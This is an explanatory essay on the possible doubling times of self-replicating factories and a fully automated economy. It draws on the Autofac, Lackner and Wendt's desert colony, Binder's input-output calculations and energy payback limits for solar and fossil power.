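But small hot objects also lose heat quickly relative to the amount they hold, which makes small furnaces wasteful. Feynman acknowledges that the Autofac's oven doesn't scale properly, though he thinks it is too small a part of the shop to matter much. A steel mill is a bigger problem. He guesses that melting less than a cubic meter of steel at a time makes no sense. A mill of that size, making five batches a day, could supply 15,000 Autofacs, weighing 750 tonnes in total, with a package each month. A colony that makes its own steel therefore needs a seed far heavier than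 50 kilograms, and its mill would be idle most of the time for the first dozen or so doublings.

Some chemical steps take the same time at any size. For example, in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder allows about a week for refining copper with electric current, because a stronger current makes the metal grow in spikes.

As the rest of a machine shrinks, its electric motors take up a larger share of it, and tolerances get harder to meet. Feynman's statement that accuracy stays the same as a machine shrinks can only refer to accuracy relative to its size. If a full-size bearing works with an error of 0.02 millimeters, one a fifth the size can tolerate only 0.004 millimeters.

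Other parts, such as processors and camera sensors, stay the same size whatever machine they go into, and so do the plants that make them. Small machines may still handle such parts faster than large ones. Freitas conjectures, in his work with Merkle, that a replicator works best with parts about the size of its own. A robot made of centimeter-sized parts would lose time if it had to assemble those parts from millimeter-sized pieces or cut them from large blocks.

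These exceptions matter most in smelting and chipmaking. Smaller machine tools may speed up growth a great deal if the owner can buy steel and chips. If the factory has to make them itself, its slowest plants may limit growth, however fast the smaller tools work.

### Small factories and large goods

An obvious objection to the Autofac is that a factory one meter across can only make small things, while an industrial or military power needs trucks, ships and power stations. Familiar factories are much bigger than their products, and the Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* suggests this is one reason engineers find compact self-copying machines hard to take seriously.

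Hall proposes separating making parts from assembling them. A machine that makes parts usually has to be bigger than the parts, but a robot that assembles them can build something much bigger than itself, as people do in a shipyard. Carl Feynman proposes that an Autofac build a slightly larger Autofac, which builds a larger one, and so on. Since small Autofacs copy themselves fastest, he would do nearly all the copying at the smallest size and scale up only at the end.

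Hall works out when to switch. Suppose one replicator has size s and the owner wants to build something of size S. After k rounds of copying there are 2^k replicators, and if they all then turn to the large job, the total time, measured in replication times, is

k + S / (s × 2^k).

More copying shortens the job but delays its start. Total time is shortest when copying stops once the replicators' combined size reaches 69 percent of S. The job then takes 1.44 replication times, as in the earlier case of a fixed deadline.

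Starting with a small machine can make growth to a given mass much faster. To produce 100,000 tonnes of heavy machinery from one 50-kilogram Autofac, the best plan takes about 22 replication times, or a little over two years. A 100-tonne factory that doubles every 1.2 years would need ten doublings, or 12 years, to reach the same mass, even though it starts with 2,000 times as much.

This comparison favors the Autofac because it assumes an unlimited supply of steel and starter packs, and because Hall's formula assumes that small machines build large ones as efficiently as they copy themselves. Hall was writing about molecular machines. His arithmetic applies at any size, but thousands of tiny lathes may not be able to make the frame of a forging press efficiently. If they can't, the owner has to switch earlier and build the intermediate sizes.

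Feynman imagines placing one Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, which has iron ore, steady wind and few people. If each machine copied itself every five weeks, there would be about 1,000 after one year and a billion after three. He estimates that a billion machines would equal a third of the world's industrial capacity. At three kilowatts each, they would draw three terawatts, close to the world's current average electricity generation. He hasn't worked out what tools and materials would be needed to build the windmills that power them.

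Freitas and Merkle see a commercial problem with all large replicators. A millionfold expansion takes 20 rounds of copying, which they put at two to 20 years. During that time investors earn nothing and may have to pay skilled people to operate the machines remotely. By the end, the factory they own may be nearly obsolete. Venture capitalists, who expect returns within three to five years, would usually refuse to invest. A government that wants industrial or military power could accept a much longer wait. If Feynman's five weeks is right, 20 rounds would take less than two years, which even a venture capitalist might accept. The factory could still become obsolete, especially if a rival started later with a better design.

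### Lackner and Wendt's desert colony

Lackner and Wendt also chose small machines, but they wanted a colony that could sustain itself on dirt, air and sunlight. Their 1995 paper, "Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems", describes a large system of robots, called auxons, that are only 10 to 30 centimeters across.

In the layout Freitas and Merkle describe, robots run on a grid of electrified ceramic track, about one for every ten square meters. Some dig up topsoil and others carry it to electric ovens, which separate out the metals and silicon. More robots shape these into machine parts and solar panels, then fit them into place. Kilns eight meters long make more track. The colony doubles every three to six months.

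Much of the design follows from the chemistry of ordinary dirt, which contains perhaps 5 percent iron, compared with 30 percent in a good mine, and has most of its metals bound to oxygen. Bass reports in *Robot, Build Thyself*, a magazine article based on interviews with both physicists, that they avoided the fluorides used in aluminum smelters because fluorine is too scarce in soil. Their process would instead remove the oxygen with silicon and carbon, at temperatures up to about 2,200 °C, and recycle its reagents. An aluminum company had already built a pilot plant that used carbon this way, but it cost too much to run.

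Freitas and Merkle point out that the physicists showed their process could supply its own chemicals, but did not list what the robots, ovens and chip plant consist of. The physicists therefore didn't show that the ten most common elements in soil would be enough to build this equipment. They also admitted that hydrogen would be very likely to leak from equipment at 1,800 °C and could explode in air.

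A colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, would need about 32 doublings, or 16 years, to cover North America, rather than the ten years Bass gives. After ten years and 20 doublings, it would cover only about 5,000 square kilometers. To cover the continent in ten years, it would have to double every 3.7 months, which is near the fast end of Lackner and Wendt's range.

The colony's robots are a little lighter than an Autofac, but the colony takes roughly three to five times as long to double because it must make its own metal, chips and power supply. The Autofac receives castings and electronics and, at first, runs on outside power. Both are paper designs, but the comparison suggests that what a factory is supplied with can matter as much as how big its machines are.

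### What duckweed and bacteria establish

Living things copy themselves much faster than any of these designs. Forethought gives doubling times of hours for some bacteria, days for fruit flies and about six weeks for rats in good conditions. Binder says the fastest microalgae and photosynthetic bacteria double every couple of hours. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double in a day or two, according to a reader's comment on Forethought's research note.

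Duckweed can double in days using sunlight and materials from water and air, so the laws of physics allow a solar-powered system to grow that fast. Forethought similarly uses fruit flies and rats to argue that advanced robots might eventually double in days or weeks. It prefers these animals to bacteria because they have brains and can do more complicated things.

None of this shows how fast furnaces and machine tools could copy themselves. Duckweed absorbs carbon dioxide and dissolved nutrients directly. Animals' task is even easier, since their food already contains proteins, fats and sugars close to the ones they need. Steelmaking requires digging up and crushing solid ore, then using a great deal of energy to break the bonds between iron and oxygen.

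The products differ just as much. The algae in a pond could double every few hours, but they wouldn't produce girders or transformers. Binder notes that algae can't generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or carry energy over long distances.

The size-speed rule also explains part of the difference. A duckweed plant is visible to the naked eye, but it is built by enormous numbers of molecular machines working at once in every cell. Its doubling time is therefore evidence about molecular manufacturing. Using it to predict how fast ordinary factories could grow assumes the molecular assemblers that a conservative design was supposed to do without.

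## How fast a fully automated economy could double with known methods

The copying times of the lunar factory and the Autofac are based on targets and rough estimates, because nobody has listed all their parts. An industrial economy is easier to study. It already makes its own steel, machine tools and power stations, and government statisticians record what goes into them. If machines did all the work, the economy would be a self-replicating factory, and those records would give a rough estimate of how fast it could copy itself.

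By Binder's count, American businesses and the public infrastructure they rely on have about $34 trillion of equipment and structures. The United States produced about $19.5 trillion of goods and services in 2017. If it could turn all of that output into equipment and structures, its capital would grow by 57 percent in a year, before subtracting wear. But that output includes services such as haircuts and restaurant meals, which can't be turned into factories. A better estimate has to account for which industries make the parts of a factory, and what those industries need in turn.

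### What each industry needs from the others

Input-output tables are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The entries for aluminum smelting include electricity, ore and machining, and those for aircraft include aluminum. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could rearm for a war with the Soviet Union. Leontief's success is some evidence that the tables can predict what a growing economy needs, although that economy was growing at an ordinary pace with human workers.

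The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the answers to compile tables of what each industry uses up in production. The latest detailed set covers 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and structures each industry holds. Estimating how fast an economy could grow requires both. For example, a bakery that doubles its output needs twice as much flour every day and a second oven, which it keeps for years.

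### An economy with two industries

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. Von Neumann worked out this rate as well as the logic of self-copying machines.

A hypothetical economy has 100 identical machines, each of which can either make machines or generate electricity. Each one making machines builds two a year and uses 10 megawatt-hours of electricity per machine built. Each one generating electricity produces 20 megawatt-hours a year. One machine in ten wears out every year.

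Suppose an economy has two industries, a machine works and a power station, with 50 machines in each. The machine works builds new machines at a rate of 100 a year, which takes all of the 1,000 megawatt-hours the power station generates annually. Ten of the new machines replace worn-out ones and 90 add to the stock. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 0.9 per year and doubles in about nine months, as long as new machines start work at once and are split equally between the two industries.

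Any other division gives slower growth. With 60 machines in the machine works, the remaining 40 generate only enough electricity for 80 new machines. With 40 in the machine works, there is plenty of electricity, but those 40 machines can make only 80 new ones. In both cases the growth rate falls to 0.7.

A real economy has hundreds of industries, but the same balance has to hold for every product:

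output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption.

In the notation of input-output analysis, this is

x = Ax + Dx + rBx + c.

Here x is the list of every industry's annual output, and c is what people consume. A gives the amount of each product that an industry uses up per unit of its output, such as the 10 megawatt-hours per machine in the example. B gives the equipment and structures it holds per unit of annual output, such as half a machine for every machine made per year. D gives how much of that capital it must replace each year. An industry that grows at rate r must also add r times its capital each year, which gives the term rBx.

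To find the maximum growth rate, set consumption to zero:

x − Ax − Dx = rBx.

The left side is what remains after industry has supplied itself and replaced what wore out, and the right side is what it needs to grow. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that one mix of outputs, with every industry producing something, satisfies the equation. The r that belongs to that mix is the von Neumann growth rate, and an economy needs those proportions to reach it. The price level doesn't affect the answer, because if steel cost twice as much, the figures for steel made and steel used would both double.

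### Binder's calculation for the United States

Binder applies this equation to 398 of the 402 American industries in the tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first part of his series on automated growth. He leaves out the four for which the tables don't track both the industry and its main product. He treats the country as a closed economy, so it has to make everything it now imports.

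He first assumes that labor is free. Even if American plants keep their present operating hours, the economy then grows at a rate of 0.61 per year and doubles in 1.1 years. The actual economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Without a shortage of workers, the economy can put far more of its output into growth.

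Binder then adds the cost of replacing the workers. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost without a break, so it can do the work of about four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, its work would cover that cost in about six weeks. He uses humanoid robots because they can replace people directly, but expects specialized machines to be cheaper for many jobs. For example, a self-driving truck makes more sense than a humanoid robot driving an ordinary truck.

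Data centers run both the robots' control systems and the systems that replace office workers. Binder prices a server with eight AI chips at $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling, power supply and network. How many people one server could replace depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain. Binder uses researcher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate, which implies about 130 workers per server.

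The equation includes robots and data centers as two more industries, each with its own factories and suppliers. They account for just 1.4 and 0.5 percent of output, respectively, and adding them lowers the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56.

Operating hours make a much bigger difference. American construction crews work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so their cranes and excavators stand idle most of the time. Binder compares four schedules: present operation, full production within existing shifts, round-the-clock staffing as in a wartime emergency, and a theoretical maximum in which every plant runs for all 168 hours. The emergency schedule still allows for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The table gives the annual growth rate as he adds further costs one at a time.

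| Costs included so far | Present hours | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labor) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and data centers | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Scarcer ores and costlier energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption of part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

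He thinks an automated economy would run between the emergency schedule and the theoretical maximum. With everything except consumption included, that means a growth rate of 0.59 to 0.95 per year, or a doubling time of 1.2 years to nine months. The range reflects only uncertainty about operating hours, not about the cost of robots, the length of the delays or the quality of the tables.

### How well the estimate holds up

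The costs of robots and computing are guesses, so Binder also tries ten times his central figures. Before accounting for depletion and delays, this lowers the growth rate at emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to a year and a half. Binder writes in his summary that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, but his table shows a reduction of about 40 percent. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, though a reduction that large could decide who leads among rivals.

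Computing could also cost more than ten times the central figure. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude, and Binder has acknowledged that growth could slow a lot if AI needed a thousand times more computing. He expects any such slowdown to be brief because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly.

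Wear matters less. The official figures assume that a machine wears out at the same rate however many hours it runs. If wear instead rises in proportion to output, the growth rate falls by about 0.025 at emergency hours and 0.09 at the theoretical maximum. The truth is probably in between, because running a factory for longer wears out its gearboxes sooner but doesn't make its buildings weather any faster.

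Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 industrial countries, using tables with only 45 industries. He set aside Ireland, where multinational companies book profits they earned elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, where the capital figures look unreliable. The remaining countries had rates close to the American rate, which is 0.54 on these coarser tables instead of 0.61. He thinks finer tables would put the typical country near 0.6.

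This rules out a peculiarity of American industry as the cause of the result, but it doesn't test the method, which is the same for every country. China, the country most readers would want to compare with the United States, is missing because Binder found no reliable data for it. He expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labor and less machinery.

The American tables cover 398 industries, but official figures on how much capital industries hold cover only about 70 broad groups, so every industry in a group gets the group's average. That average can hide one product that is unusually slow to make. The equation assumes that producers can always make more of a group's capital in the same proportions.

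### Consumption

The doubling times so far assume that the economy reinvests everything. If its owners reinvest only a share s of what remains after replacing worn-out capital, the growth rate is roughly s times the von Neumann rate. Reinvesting half therefore doubles the doubling time, to about 20 months by Binder's estimate. The flow of goods to consumers doubles just as often, so after a few years people would be consuming more than if they had never let the economy grow.

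How much would they choose to consume? Economists often start from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

growth rate = (von Neumann rate − ρ) / η.

ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value to them. With ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5, a von Neumann rate of 0.95 becomes a growth rate of 0.57, which matches the last row of Binder's table. Estimates of η mostly range from 1 to 2. A higher ρ would fit a world in which people feared war or some other catastrophe, because they would see less point in saving for a future that might not arrive.

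The formula describes a single planner with no competitors. A country competing for power has a strong reason to consume less than such a planner would. Binder gives the example of two equal countries that could both grow at 0.80 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about 2.2 times as much as the second after two years, without better machines or an earlier start. Its government would have to hold down consumption, as the United States and the Soviet Union both did during the Second World War, though at much lower growth rates.

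### Changing the recipes

All these figures assume that industry keeps making each product with its 2017 recipe, the same amounts of materials and equipment per unit of output, but recipes change over time. *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth* (Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn, 2026) documents that services have supplied a rising share of both the inputs that American industries use up and the new capital they install. In their model, the inputs that industries use up are complements, meaning that a producer can't easily replace an expensive one with more of another.

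Binder argues that automation would change production recipes in ways that speed up growth. Present methods economize on workers because they are expensive, and use a lot of durable equipment because low interest rates make it cheap to finance. In an automated economy, labor would cost about 8 percent of present wages, and capital tied up in one place could otherwise be producing more capital elsewhere.

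The first step in the estimate is to remove equipment and services that only human workers need. A mine run by machines does not need a canteen, a payroll department or trucks with driver's cabs. The largest saving is office space. Removing these items alone gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year at emergency hours, if automated crews build as fast as the best crews do today.

In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI managers could close about a third of the overall spread in productivity, the part that researchers have linked to management, research, information technology and workers' education. This adds only a little to growth, partly because some of the improvement saves labor, which is already cheap.

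Shorter-lived equipment could matter more. The annual cost of holding a machine is roughly

price × (return available elsewhere + wear rate).

A $100 machine that lasts 30 years wears out at about 3.3 percent a year, and an $80 machine that lasts ten years wears out at 10 percent. If capital can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, the durable machine costs $8.33 a year in wear and forgone returns, and the less durable one costs $12. If capital can grow at 80 percent a year, the durable machine costs $83 and the other $72. The extra durability is then no longer worth its price, because for most of the machine's 30 years the economy will be more than a thousand times larger and the machine will add little to its output.

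The last change is to use more labor and less machinery. Making all four changes to the 2017 recipes raises the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41 per year, a doubling time of about six months.

Binder reaches similar rates by a separate route. He repeats the free-labor calculation with older American tables and finds that the von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947, as manufacturers replaced workers with more and better machines. This raised output per worker, but it also raised the capital needed per unit of output, which is what limits growth once labor is cheap. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers may therefore suit an automated economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more equipment per ton of steel.

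An automated economy couldn't rely only on methods from 1947, since nobody then knew how to make robots or modern chips. Binder compares 97 products, such as aluminum and electricity, that have changed little enough to make the comparison reasonable. For each one, his program chooses the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017, while robots and computing always use 2017 methods. The methods chosen for heavy industrial products mostly come from the earliest of these years, and those for machinery mostly come from 1987. If he allows this choice only for products he can compare in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, and removes what only human workers need, the rate is 1.12 per year. With all 97 products, better management and shorter-lived equipment, it reaches 1.69 to 1.84.

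His central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The slower end has much better support. A machine-run plant needs no offices, and a ton of aluminum in 1963 was much the same as a ton today. Together, these arguments give a doubling time of about seven months.

The four-month figure depends on weaker steps. Claude, an AI model, estimated how much lighter designers could make each type of equipment, but had no test data. Binder inferred how readily firms would replace machinery with labor from their responses to small changes in wages, then applied the result to a wage drop of more than 90 percent. For many kinds of machinery, he compared old and new output by inflation-adjusted price, which can't fully capture changes in quality. He also hasn't recalculated how fast the new recipes would use up resources.

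### A second estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made a simpler estimate in Forethought's 2025 note on the industrial explosion. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so they would need about two years to produce capital worth as much as their own. Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for the cost of robot labor. They also think that highly capable AI managers could shorten the time by a factor of two to four, and that construction would lengthen it slightly. Their final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less.

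Davidson and Hadshar also estimate the doubling time from how soon a humanoid robot would earn its own cost, though they put less weight on this method. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes that the manufacturer can spread the cost of its factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, new factories have to pay for themselves within about a year, so the factory cost included in each robot's price rises tenfold. Building factories in weeks instead of the usual one or two years would also be very expensive, if it is possible at all. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, and cheaper engineering and management bring it back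 to about one.

The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it seems, because the first approach is essentially his calculation with a single industry. Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting it. The approach leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers depend on, and assumes that factories now making shoes and soft drinks could produce machine tools of equal value. Binder's larger calculation addresses both problems and still gives a doubling time of about a year, so these simplifications don't seem to affect the result much.

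Davidson and Hadshar are not quite consistent about the doubling time. Their table gives about one year, but when they turn from the simplified case to the real world they write "on the order of a few years". As a precedent, they cite the production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which has doubled about every two years. A much larger economy supplied the materials, machinery and workers for those products, so they are a better guide to how fast robot production could grow at first than to how fast a whole economy could keep doubling.

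### Why growth would start slowly

A von Neumann growth rate applies only to an economy that already has its industries in the right proportions, and no economy today does. The table lists the industries that matter most in Binder's fastest-growing economy alongside their share of American output today.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share at the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
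| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

In the two-industry example, suppose the 100 machines start with 90 in the power station and ten in the machine works, and most of the electricity goes to waste. The ten can make only 20 machines a year. If every new machine goes to the machine works and nobody replaces worn-out generators, the two industries reach equal size after 1.1 years, with about 81 machines each. From then on, both grow at 0.9 per year. Electricity generation reaches twice its original level after about two years and doubles again nine months later.

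Binder modeled the same process for the United States, using 71 broad industries to keep the calculation manageable. In the model, a planner continually decides which industries to expand. No industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows, people keep consuming as much as they do today, and foreign trade stays the same. The best plan is to build up machinery, metals and construction first, whatever the planner wants in the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip saves time by detouring to the highway.

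Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take the longest of the essential industries to double. They already make up a large part of the economy, so there is less spare capacity to redirect, and new power stations need a lot of equipment. Every other industry needs energy, so Binder uses the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table gives his results for emergency operating hours.

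| Share of output invested | Average construction delay | First doubling of utilities | Further time to second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | none | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Up to 50% | half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Up to 30% | half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Up to 30% | one year | 6.7 years | more than 3.3 years |

Thirty percent is roughly the share the United States saves now, before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out capital. In the cases Binder finds most plausible, energy output first doubles after four to five years, and the second doubling takes about half as long. Investing more than about 70 percent gains almost nothing in the early years, because the factories that make machines can't use the extra investment.

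Binder finds that tearing down what the economy no longer needs and reusing the materials and equipment would save the planner a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, many of them in shops, offices and houses. People are still using most of them, and a house contains little that would help to build a steel mill.

A rival would have more warning than a one-year doubling time suggests. This kind of growth would take several years to show up in total energy output, although orders for machine tools and metals would rise much sooner. But a rival that waited for energy output to double would have less time to respond than it might expect, because by then the economy would have shifted its mix of industries and be growing at close to its full speed.

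### An automated sector inside an ordinary economy

Automated industry might instead begin as a small sector that grows with money from outside. Let K be its capital, Y the annual output of the ordinary economy, and f the share of that output that investors send to the automated sector. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so

dK/dt = rK + fY.

If it starts with nothing and the ordinary economy stays the same size, its capital after t years is

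K = (fY/r) × (e^(rt) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the ordinary economy. If it needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output, that happens after

t = (1/r) × ln(1 + rk/f).

Physical investment such as structures, equipment and housing takes about 13 percent of American output, so 13 percent is a rough upper limit for f. With f at that limit, r = 0.59 and k = 3, close to the ratio for the present economy, total output doubles in about four and a half years. With f at 0.1 percent, it doubles in just under 13 years. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about eight years because the sector soon grows mainly from its own output. When f is low, each halving of it adds about one doubling time of the sector, or 1.2 years.

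The ratio of 3 includes houses and offices, which the automated sector wouldn't need. With k = 1.7, the 13 percent case takes 3.7 years. But the formula is too optimistic in one way, because it assumes investors can immediately turn any of the economy's output into machines. The 71-industry model drops that assumption, and its first doubling times are still in the same range of a few years.

### Robots in the model and robots in 2026

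The transition model requires many robots quickly. At emergency hours, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Each robot does the work of about four full-time employees, so 20 million would replace about 80 million people.

Actual production is tiny by comparison. In May 2025, Forethought counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever built, including some social robots that may not qualify. In August 2026, Binder still described production of the robots his model needs as near zero. The largest plants that opened in 2026 can each make about 10,000 humanoids a year. Making 20 million robots in four years would take 500 of those plants running at full capacity from the first day.

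Going from 100,000 robots to 20 million takes between seven and eight doublings, or one about every six months. That is faster than the economy doubles, but a small industry can outgrow the wider economy by drawing on established suppliers. Humanoids use the same kinds of metal parts, motors, batteries and electronics as cars, and Binder expects their production to become an industry of comparable size. As a check, he cites a supply-chain study in which the research group Epoch AI found that producing 5 to 15 million humanoids a year would be plausible by 2030 if demand rose very sharply.

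The hardware targets therefore look hard to meet but possible. Meeting them wouldn't show that the robots could do the work. The humanoids in UBTECH's own plant mostly carry materials, whereas the model treats every robot as a full replacement for workers who weld, wire, inspect and repair.

### Starting from full automation

Binder estimates that energy output would double four to five years after machines become able to do every job in every industry. The calculation assumes that investors respond at once and that automated builders already know how to work quickly. He accepts that a real transition could be slower on either count. It could also be faster if industry had already been expanding its machine-making capacity before full automation arrived.

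A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That is a fair description of input-output calculations, which assume automation and work out what the existing stock of equipment would then allow. Binder similarly argues that economists who predict slow growth implicitly assume full automation won't happen. He says this may be correct, "but it is a claim about technology rather than economics".

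Davidson and Hadshar expect automation to arrive gradually. In their first stage, AI systems use phones and sensors to tell human workers what to do next, and also redesign whole factories. Forethought's rough guess is that this could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over, with a factor of two from better individual work, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving to manual jobs.

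A tenfold gain would shorten the slow start considerably, but it is hard to reconcile with Binder's figures. Running every American plant every hour of the week only slightly more than doubles his growth rate. Most of the gain would have to come from getting several times as much out of each machine-hour, but the best plants in a typical industry now get only about 50 percent more from their inputs than the average plant. Better-directed workers could still help in industries where labor, rather than equipment, limits output. Construction is probably the most important of these, because its crews work only 40 hours a week and its share of output has to quadruple.

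## Energy as a limit on the growth rate

In Binder's model of the transition, electricity and other utilities took the longest of the essential industries to double. Energy could also limit growth afterward, because power stations, solar panels and cables take energy to build. The faster an economy grows, the larger the share of its energy that goes into building new energy equipment, and at some growth rate, that would take all of it.

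### How payback time limits growth

Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. Suppose a solar panel, with its share of frames and cables, takes 480 kilowatt-hours to build and delivers 300 kilowatt-hours a year. Its payback time is 1.6 years. A field of 1,000 such panels generates 300,000 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to build 625 more. The field can grow at a rate of at most 0.625 per year, so it takes at least 1.1 years to double.

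More generally, let P be a power system's annual output and T its payback time in years. Each additional unit of annual output takes T units of energy to build. If a share s of the output goes into building, then

dP/dt = sP/T,

and the growth rate is s/T. Since s can't be more than 1,

r ≤ 1/T,

and the doubling time is at least 0.693 × T. Reaching this limit would take all the electricity, with none left to run computers or make robots. If half the electricity goes to other uses, the maximum growth rate is half as high.

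Equipment also wears out. If every panel lasts L years, the limit becomes

rT = 1 − e^(−rL).

For panels that last 25 years, the last term is negligible at these growth rates. But a panel with an energy payback time of one year that also lasts only one year can at most replace itself. Short-lived panels make sense only if they generate the energy used to make them in much less time than they last.

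The limit applies to a power system that supplies the energy for its own expansion. Coal plants can power the factories that make solar panels, and as long as coal supplies most of the energy, solar power can grow faster than 1/T.

### Solar power and fossil fuels with present technology

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder uses the American input-output tables to calculate payback times for whole industries. Steel mills need steel just as power stations need energy, so he works out how long each industry would take to make enough of its own product to replace its equipment, including what its suppliers use. He assumes full automation and emergency hours, and leaves out capital that only human workers need.

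He compares the present energy mix, mostly fossil fuels, with an economy run entirely on electricity from large solar plants.

| Industry | Payback time with the present mix | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.082 years | 1.566 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 years | 0.011 years |
| Machine tools | 0.079 years | 0.079 years |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 years | 0.053 years |
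| Computing | 0.028 years | 0.028 years |

With the present energy mix, the whole economy can grow at 1.15 per year and double in about seven months. With solar electricity, it can grow at only 0.48 per year and double in 1.4 years. Binder doesn't list construction delays among the costs in this comparison, so the rates are more useful for comparing energy sources than for predicting growth.

Multiplying the growth rate by the payback time gives the share of electricity that goes into expanding the electricity supply. The share is about 9 percent with the present mix and 75 percent with solar. Energy isn't the only constraint, even with the present mix. An economy that didn't have to produce energy would still have to make its steel and machine tools, so its growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5.

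Solar growth could also be slower than 0.48. Binder describes the electric industry in this comparison as solar panels and doesn't mention batteries, but batteries lowered growth substantially in the first part of his series. For an economy that runs on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, he gives doubling times "closer to two years than one".

### Why fossil fuels look faster

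Payback time includes the energy used to make equipment, but not the energy in the fuel. A gas well and a gas-fired power station are small for the energy they deliver because ancient organisms already collected the sunlight and geological processes concentrated its energy, whereas a solar economy has to build its own collectors.

Oil would be the first fuel to run short. In the first part of his series, Binder estimated that building an economy five times the present size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, while only about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Natural gas would last until the economy was roughly eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last longer.

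Climate damage would come well before that. The world emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels. If that amount doubled every seven months, total emissions over the next three years would be about a trillion tonnes, enough to warm the planet by nearly half a degree Celsius on climate scientists' central estimate. The next seven months would add as much again.

A government competing for power might accept this damage, since the whole world would share it while the government kept the industrial gain. If two economies start out equal and grow at 1.15 and 0.48 per year, the one burning fossil fuels will be about 7.5 times as large after three years. The government could also burn fossil fuels for the first few doublings and use the energy to build solar equipment. The solar payback time would then limit growth only once fossil fuels supplied a small part of the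 energy. This seems more likely than using only fossil fuels or only solar, at least for a country with plenty of coal or gas.

Nuclear fission could also power a much larger economy. Binder finds that solar, fossil and nuclear plants could all generate the energy used to build them in days or weeks if engineers got close to the physical limits. He sets nuclear power aside because reactors are large and slow to build. Energy used t years before a reactor starts running could instead have gone into other equipment and grown by a factor of e^(rt), where r is the annual growth rate. If construction takes five years and uses energy at a constant rate, the delay multiplies the reactor's effective energy requirement by about four when r is 0.48, and by almost 30 when r is 1. Fusion plants would probably face longer delays, and wind and hydroelectric power are too limited in scale.

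### Checking the solar payback time

The 1.6-year figure comes from accounts kept in dollars. Life-cycle studies instead list the materials in a solar plant and add up the energy needed to make them. Binder finds that published life-cycle estimates broadly match his own, and that a large plant with today's silicon panels takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it.

Published energy payback times for solar panels can look too short because most studies credit a panel with the fuel that a conventional power station would have burned to generate the same electricity. If the station turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity, each kilowatt-hour from the panel counts as 2.5, and a payback time of one year becomes less than five months. An economy that runs on solar electricity has no such fuel to save, so the longer figure is the relevant one. Payback also takes about twice as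 long in northern Germany as in a desert, because a panel there gets about half as much sun.

Some gap between payback times of one year and 1.6 years is expected, because input-output tables include services and distant suppliers that life-cycle studies usually leave out. A payback time of one year would raise the growth limit from 0.64 to 1 per year, but energy would still keep a solar economy below the 1.15 per year that Binder calculates for the present mix.

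His fossil-fuel figures have less support in the literature. He says published payback times are around one year for present energy sources in general, but he calculates about a month for today's mostly fossil-fueled power stations. The gap between solar and fossil-fuel payback times is therefore less certain than the solar payback time.

### A solar system designed to copy itself

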